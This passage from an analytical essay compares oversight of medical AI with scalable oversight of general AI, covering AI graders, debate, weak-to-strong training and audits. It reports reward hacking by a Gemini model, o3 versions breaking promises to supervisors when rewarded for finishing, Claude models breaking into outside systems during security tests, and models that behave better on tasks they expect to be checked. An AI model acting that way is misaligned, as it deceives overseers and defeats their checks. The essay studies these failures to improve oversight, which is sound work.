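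The third layer is a review for faults after the conversation ends. Another language model scores every conversation, and clinicians read some of them, giving priority to those with safety alerts, low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of conversations that the model didn't flag.

The clinicians found two faults that led to changes. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in conflicts with others, partly because it had accumulated so much of the client's account of events. The company shortened the coach's memory, and the coach's scores on this measure improved.

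Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations with low AI scores as in unflagged ones. The scores are therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but they may still miss most of the poor conversations. Suppose the AI flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians would judge 40% of the flagged ones and 10% of the rest to be poor. The flagged group then contains 40 poor conversations and the unflagged group 90. The random sample is the main way to find out how many poor conversations the AI scorer misses.

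Even in the random sample, a clinician reading a transcript can't see what happened to the client afterwards. The company reports that the AI scorer found clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 62% of conversations. That doesn't show whether their mental health improved, or whether a client who sounded hopeful was in danger a week later.

### AI juries

Researchers can also have a jury of several language models grade another AI's work, then combine their verdicts. In June 2026 the FDA began an 18-month, $1.29 million contract with Cognita Imaging to test this approach on radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The jury will grade reports written by people and by AI for about a million examinations, and radiologists will review the cases with important disagreements. Studies with human readers usually cover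 only a few hundred cases, so the jury could reveal problems with rare diseases or particular scanners that those studies would miss.

The jury builds on an earlier method that compares AI-written reports with radiologists' reports. If the jury works the same way, it can detect when the AI left out a tumour that the radiologist described. But if the radiologist missed the tumour too, neither report will mention it and the jury will find no discrepancy.

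AI graders have difficulty with omissions even when the correct report mentions the missing finding. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) tested whether language models could count errors inserted into reports. The models detected most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report omitted more than one.

### HealthBench and the limits of physicians' grades

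HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer questions in 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for good answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks the answers against them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve answers written by models from September 2024. By April 2025, the newest models outscored doctors working alone, and doctors could no longer improve the models' answers by editing them.

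On this test, having a doctor revise the AI's answer had stopped helping. The doctors may have had nothing useful to add, or their additions may not have counted under the scoring criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the test may favour AI.

GPT-4.1 seems to be about as good a grader as a physician. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that it agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the grading decisions. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although most of it remained unexplained.

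Even with perfect agreement, expert labels would limit which errors the evaluation can detect, because a model loses no points for an error that none of the physicians who wrote the criteria thought of.

The models have improved since 2025. On a harder test, HealthBench Professional, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) then reported that, across 3,500 reviewed responses, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians. Because physicians did the grading, the models' lead is less likely to come from an AI grader favouring AI writing.

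OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, and another team got a different result. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians with ample time and reference materials outscored the strongest model on 200 cases from Chinese online consultations, a setting where patients often send images. Physicians may therefore still be able to improve AI answers on some tasks.

OpenAI also uses automated monitors to look for factual problems in ChatGPT's health answers. It says the share of answers with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. The answers probably improved, but the share would also fall if a new model made mistakes that the monitors detected less often.

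### When checkers share blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of an AI's errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. For anything in between, where *m* is the share each checker misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses:

share both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

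| Correlation between misses | Errors both checkers miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

The 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), who measured it in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* as the average correlation between the errors of ten AI judges. Even this modest correlation nearly triples the number of errors that two checkers would both miss. It also means that the ten judges provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones:

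10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8.

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on general language tasks and found that they were worth two or three independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. Replacing a panel's weaker models with better ones could therefore make the remaining errors more similar.

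There is similar evidence from medicine. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 difficult cases from real patients, most involving bones and joints. The systems passed only 47 of 224 attempts, and all seven failed the same 11 cases. If their failures had been independent, we would expect about six such cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. Any two systems got the same verdict 74% of the time, compared with 67% expected by chance, which implies a correlation of about 0.23.

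Sharma and colleagues chose cases that they expected to defeat AI systems, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how the systems perform on ordinary patients. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer. The shared failures on open questions, such as the hip fracture, are better evidence of common blind spots, because the researchers had taken several of the wrong multiple-choice options from answers the systems had already given.

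A clinician and an AI may complement each other better than two AIs do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. But this independence is easily lost when the AI answers after the clinician. In a small analysis of 58 cases from another trial, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Clinicians and AI can also find the same cases hard. For example, mammogram lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI too.

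A hospital can measure the overlap by having clinicians and the AI assess the same cases separately, then checking both against a reference standard. In an invented example from the same paper, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.7% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The paper proposes accepting a model only if the audit is precise enough to rule out an overlap more than 1.2 times what independence would produce. At these error rates, clinicians and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, and few hospitals could find that many cases with confirmed answers.

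Some checks can find errors without a confirmed answer. If a model's answer changes from "fracture" to "no fracture" when a question about the same scan is reworded, one of the two answers must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check fails when models share an error and make it consistently.

### Sending doubtful cases to another test

An AI can also leave a case undecided when its confidence is low. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The hospital sends the 100 least certain cases for a further test, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. If the test is accurate, it corrects those 30, but the other 20 remain because the AI was more confident about them. The hospital could test more patients, but it would reach the errors the AI was most confident about last.

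AI systems are often confident when they are wrong. In the *ClinEdge* tests, none of the 177 failed answers contained an expression of uncertainty or a request for a better image. In the Boston clinic study, AMIE's uncertainty fell during a conversation by about as much when its final list of diagnoses was wrong as when it was right.

Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, tested another warning sign by slightly altering chest X-rays and measuring how much the models' responses changed. On the images where responses changed most, the models' sensitivity to disease was 20 to 30 percentage points lower, even though their confidence was high. This measure could help a hospital choose cases for review without knowing the right answers. It would still miss an error that the model repeats on the altered images.

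The choice of second opinion matters as much as the choice of cases, and the best second opinion is usually a physically different test. Sending a doubtful ECG to a cardiologist, or to another ECG model, adds little if the tracing doesn't contain the answer. An echocardiogram shows the heart valves and measures the blood flowing through them. It can be wrong too, for example if the ultrasound beam doesn't line up with the blood flow, but this has little to do with why an ECG model would fail.

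In the first section's example, the ECG model cleared 730 patients, ten of whom had aortic stenosis. A second ECG model with the same accuracy would find seven or eight of the ten if its errors were independent, but none if it missed the same patients. Scanning the 100 cleared patients with the highest scores might find several, but it would miss anyone with a low score. Scanning 73 of the cleared patients at random would find only one of the ten on average, but each of the ten would have the same chance of being found, whatever their score.

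REDMOD's users have no such test, so if it wrongly clears someone, the first independent evidence of the error may come when the tumour becomes visible on a later scan.

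## What does medicine suggest for supervising AI that is stronger than its supervisors?

Developers of general-purpose AI expect to face a problem similar to that of REDMOD's users, because their systems may become better than the people checking them at writing code, doing research and giving advice. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. The main proposals are debate between AI systems, criticism written by AI, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. Each has worked in some experiments, but the gains are mostly modest.

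### Testing a method while someone still knows the answer

Researchers can't grade an oversight method on questions that nobody can answer, so they test it on questions that experts can. In an approach called sandwiching, the AI knows more than one group of people but less than another. The less expert group uses the AI to answer questions, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) credits Bowman and colleagues with formalising the approach in 2022. If a method brings novices up to the experts' level, it might later help experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

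The EchoNext comparison resembled a sandwiching experiment, with cardiologists as the novices and echocardiograms in place of the experts. It was a more demanding test because experts can reveal only the mistakes they recognise, so a method could pass a sandwiching test and still miss errors that experts overlook. The cardiologists with AI help did worse than the model alone, so showing people a stronger model's answer was not enough.

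### Debate and criticism

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people and several AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. For comparison, some judges had a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

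| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate and a weighted group vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because people who guessed again between the two statements would have risen from 41% to about 50%. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 58% is better than guessing. The group with a single adviser started at 51%, so guessing again would not have raised its score. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance.

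Other evidence makes debate's advantage for human judges more believable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's final judgements of claims about COVID-19 correlated more strongly with the truth after a debate (0.41) than after hearing one adviser (0.20). *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result.

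A clinician reading one AI's recommendation also has a single adviser, although medical AI isn't told to argue for the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this handicap by letting each model argue for its own conclusion. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model, the critic, accepted or disputed the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference.

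The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding fits the dermatology study, where physicians often gave up right answers because a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

AI criticism can also help people directly. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies found that it helped reviewers notice flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems. They also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. Oversight worked best in the debate game, but success rates fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

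Debate between two AIs would probably help a doctor most when the facts are in the record. One AI could point out that the other had ignored a patient's abdominal pain, and the doctor could check the transcript. But debate can't reveal a tumour on a scan if neither AI can find it.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, although it would repeat every mistake if it copied the labels perfectly. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a mathematical account in which the strong model already has relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the weak labels draw it out. But the paper also cites evidence that developers need to stop this training early, before the strong model starts to fit the weaker model's errors.

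*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to use weak labels only where the strong model needs them. It trains a second program to predict which questions the strong model can already answer. This program, trained on one set of questions, also worked to some degree on other subjects and harder questions. That is promising, but a developer relying on the program would still need some confirmed answers to find out when its predictions were wrong.

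In the knee X-ray study, the radiologists' grades were weak labels that missed signs related to patients' pain. A strong model trained on such grades could probably use those signs only if it had already learned elsewhere what they meant.

### When approval is the reward

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. The score can come from a person's rating, another AI or an automatic test. If it comes from clinicians' ratings, training can reinforce errors that the clinicians don't notice.

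Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, 100 contain errors that clinicians can see, and 100 contain errors they can't. Clinicians approve everything except the visible errors, so the model earns 900 approvals. Training could correct the 100 visible errors, raising the number of right answers to 900, or replace them with errors that clinicians don't notice, leaving it at 800. Approvals rise to 1,000 either way, so clinicians can't tell from the ratings whether the model has become more accurate or only more convincing.

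Kenton and colleagues observed a version of this in mathematics. They trained a Gemini model to solve problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging the solutions, and kept the true answers aside. As training continued, the judge's approval rose while the share of right answers fell, a problem researchers call reward hacking. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a copy of the model criticised each solution.

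The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its criticisms grew much longer and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated error. In medicine, such a limit might cut the detail that a doctor needs to check a claim.

A model can also come to follow whatever it has learned about its grader. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two kinds of model apart by training copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. The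 researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

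These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied across coding tasks, and the study didn't test medical advice. Still, it gives a reason to worry that a model trained on clinicians' ratings could learn what clinicians tend to approve and seek their approval even when that conflicts with the patient's interests.

Højmark and colleagues compare a model that follows its grader with a pneumonia model that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The pneumonia model also gave right answers for the wrong reason, but testing it at a new hospital could expose the shortcut. A model that follows its grader may keep scoring well at every hospital where the same kind of clinician grades it.

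### What carries over from the clinic

The clinical evidence most strongly supports judging AI by outcomes instead of approval. The mathematics experiment suggests how much this can matter. When trained on the true answers, the model reached 77.3% accuracy at its best, compared with 72.6% when trained on the weaker judge's approval. Debate reached 74.7%, closing a little under half the gap.

The outcomes used to check an AI still have to measure what matters. Epic's first sepsis model predicted sepsis under a definition that relied on billing codes. Successful treatment can also make a correct warning look false. In the o3 experiment, the invented documents described an automatic code grader. Code can pass an automatic test without doing what its users need, so replacing human ratings with tests reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

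Setting aside a random sample for checks that take too much work to run on every case can also help in supervising AI, though it works much better for common errors than for rare ones. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its Claude models' work and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system during a security test. The search missed a set of records of work done with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January.

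Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that misses more than half of such incidents could still find these four by luck.

Medicine would address this uncertainty by having experts read a random sample of the 472 million unflagged records. But if they read 3,000 and found no faults, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 472,000 records. A sample of that size would give a good estimate of a fault that affected one record in 20. Very rare faults also require targeted searches, although these mainly find what their designers thought to look for.

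Medicine also gives developers a reason to test the human and the AI as one system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight by how much it reduces harm, so having a person in the process isn't enough. They note that finding errors depends partly on whether they are detectable, and that overseers can introduce new ones. For a brain-scan AI, their framework adds a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for drift.

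A developer could follow this advice by comparing the AI alone, the AI with a reviewer, and the AI with a reviewer and a critic. The comparison should include the AI alone because the override experiments show that a reviewer can make a good system worse. For work with no reliable outcome to measure, however, the comparison would only show which arrangement the graders preferred.

The benefit of independent checks is harder to carry over from medicine. An echocardiogram supplies evidence that an ECG lacks, but in both the Carro and Kenton experiments, the opposing sides were copies of the same model. Giving them opposite goals encourages them to look for different things, but it doesn't give either one knowledge that the other lacks. In programming, a critic can still provide independent evidence by supplying an input that makes the code fail, which the judge can run without trusting the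 critic. There is no comparable test for advice about a company's ten-year strategy.

The easiest lesson to apply is to limit what an AI may do when verification is slow. A clinic might start with insulin dosing, where mistakes show within days. Similarly, a developer could let an AI edit a copy of a database but require approval before it deletes the original.

These limits have drawbacks in both settings. Waiting for proof that REDMOD saves lives means some patients will miss an early diagnosis, and restricting a useful research system could delay a treatment. The case for limits is strongest when an action is irreversible and acting quickly has little benefit. Approval adds little protection if the person giving it can't judge the action.

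### Where the comparison breaks down

Several features of clinical AI make it easier to supervise than much other AI work. The table compares it with an AI that writes software and one that advises a government on a single major decision.

| | AI that reads scans for cancer | AI that writes software | AI that advises on one major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors show | Usually within a few years | Often quickly, though some security flaws stay hidden | Perhaps never |
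| Similar cases to learn from | Thousands | Millions | Few or none |
| Who suffers from one error | One patient | Possibly everyone who uses the software | Possibly a whole population |
| Whether checking could change the output | No | Possibly | Possibly |

None of these contrasts is complete. Some medical errors are never discovered, such as the removal of an overdiagnosed cancer. A fault in one medical model can also affect patients at every hospital that uses it. But those patients are harmed one at a time, so investigators can notice a pattern and pause the model before most of the harm occurs. If a single AI decision disabled a power grid, there would be no earlier cases to show that the system was unsafe.

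Repetition helps people supervise much of what general AI does, because developers can pool millions of conversations or programming tasks just as hospitals pool scans. It helps less with an unusual request whose consequences depend on circumstances that won't recur. Calibration can't be clearly tested in such cases either. For example, a government that receives a single forecast of a 10% risk can't tell from the result whether 10% was right.

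The last row of the table matters most for random audits. REDMOD gives a scan the same score whether or not a pathologist will later examine the patient's pancreas, so an audit measures how the model behaves on all similar patients. An audit would not measure this if the model behaved differently when it had learned to expect grading.

Suppose a model can detect which tasks will be checked, and makes a serious error in 1% of those tasks and 10% of the rest. An audit will find an error rate of about 1%, and auditing more tasks will only make that wrong figure more precise. Medicine's usual remedy for verification bias, checking a random sample of patients, doesn't correct this, because the model behaves differently on the tasks that are checked.

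Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence that this concern is realistic, because what the late o3 version learned about its grader strongly affected its behaviour. This isn't evidence that such a model has lasting goals of its own, since it could follow the grader simply because training rewarded that habit. Either cause could still make an audit's result misleading.

Medical language models belong partly in the right-hand columns. A hospital that uses one to plan treatment is using a general-purpose system trained much like a coding assistant, so it can't assume that the model, like REDMOD, behaves the same whether or not it is checked.

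### Why the easier case is still a warning

Medicine can teach us something about supervising general AI even though the problems are very different, because the differences mostly make medicine the easier case and oversight there has still gone badly. The pulse oximeter's errors went largely unaddressed for decades, hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders showed how poorly it performed, and very few AI devices have been through trials that measured patients' outcomes.

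This argument is strong as a warning about institutions. In each case, researchers knew how to do the check, but the companies, hospitals and regulators involved did too little to make sure someone did it. Developers of general AI also face commercial pressure to release products, and often face less outside regulation.

Medicine's experience is weaker as evidence that oversight can't work. Many of these failures came from neglect, which better rules or funding could reduce. Laboratories' control samples and Sweden's breast-screening trial show that institutions can look for errors that clinicians can't see.

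AI companies also have some advantages over hospitals. A hospital often can't connect an AI's old output to a patient's later diagnosis, while Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of stored records within weeks of finding a problem. A company can also rerun an old model on the same task, whereas a doctor can't repeat a patient's treatment from the same starting point. These advantages help with errors that leave recognisable traces, but they don't provide the right answer when nobody knows it.

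### An outside review of a safety case

Reviews of AI companies' safety claims show these problems arising in practice. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the chance of catastrophic harm from models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend (misaligned models). It argues, partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

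That experience is useful, but how useful depends on how well anyone could have detected a problem in those models. A model with a fault that nobody found would count as a good earlier experience. The British prostate study had a similar gap, because almost none of the men who were negative on every test had a biopsy.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

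In clinical terms, they doubted the sensitivity of the test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous fault, and a set of tests wrongly flags 5% of safe models. If the tests detect 90% of dangerous faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they detect only 30%, it lowers the chance only to about 8%. The clean result looks the same in both cases, and nobody has a large collection of models with known faults to measure sensitivity with.

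Developers can deliberately train models to misbehave, and Anthropic's report draws on experience of this kind. Researchers can use these models as a laboratory uses control samples, to check whether a test finds faults they know how to create. Those faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

The reviewers accepted the conclusion for a reason similar to the one that makes a doctor confident a 25-year-old doesn't have pancreatic cancer. The doctor's confidence comes mostly from how rare the disease is at that age, so a weak test does little harm. But a model's potential for harm rises with its abilities, as a patient's risk rises with age, so a safety case that rests on limited abilities will need better tests for each more capable model.

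An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence about the model's abilities, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". One answer may not matter much, but researchers can make the same kind of mistake when they count an ungraded heart valve as healthy.

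The October review also had limits. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that appear only in that version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but it did neither, and the conclusions didn't change.

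Anthropic acknowledges several of the same weaknesses. Its report says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole field shares this difficulty, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests are not conclusive, since training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Medicine at least has agreed definitions of sensitivity and specificity, and often a definitive test to measure them against. An outside reviewer of a general AI system may lack such a test even with full access to a company's records.
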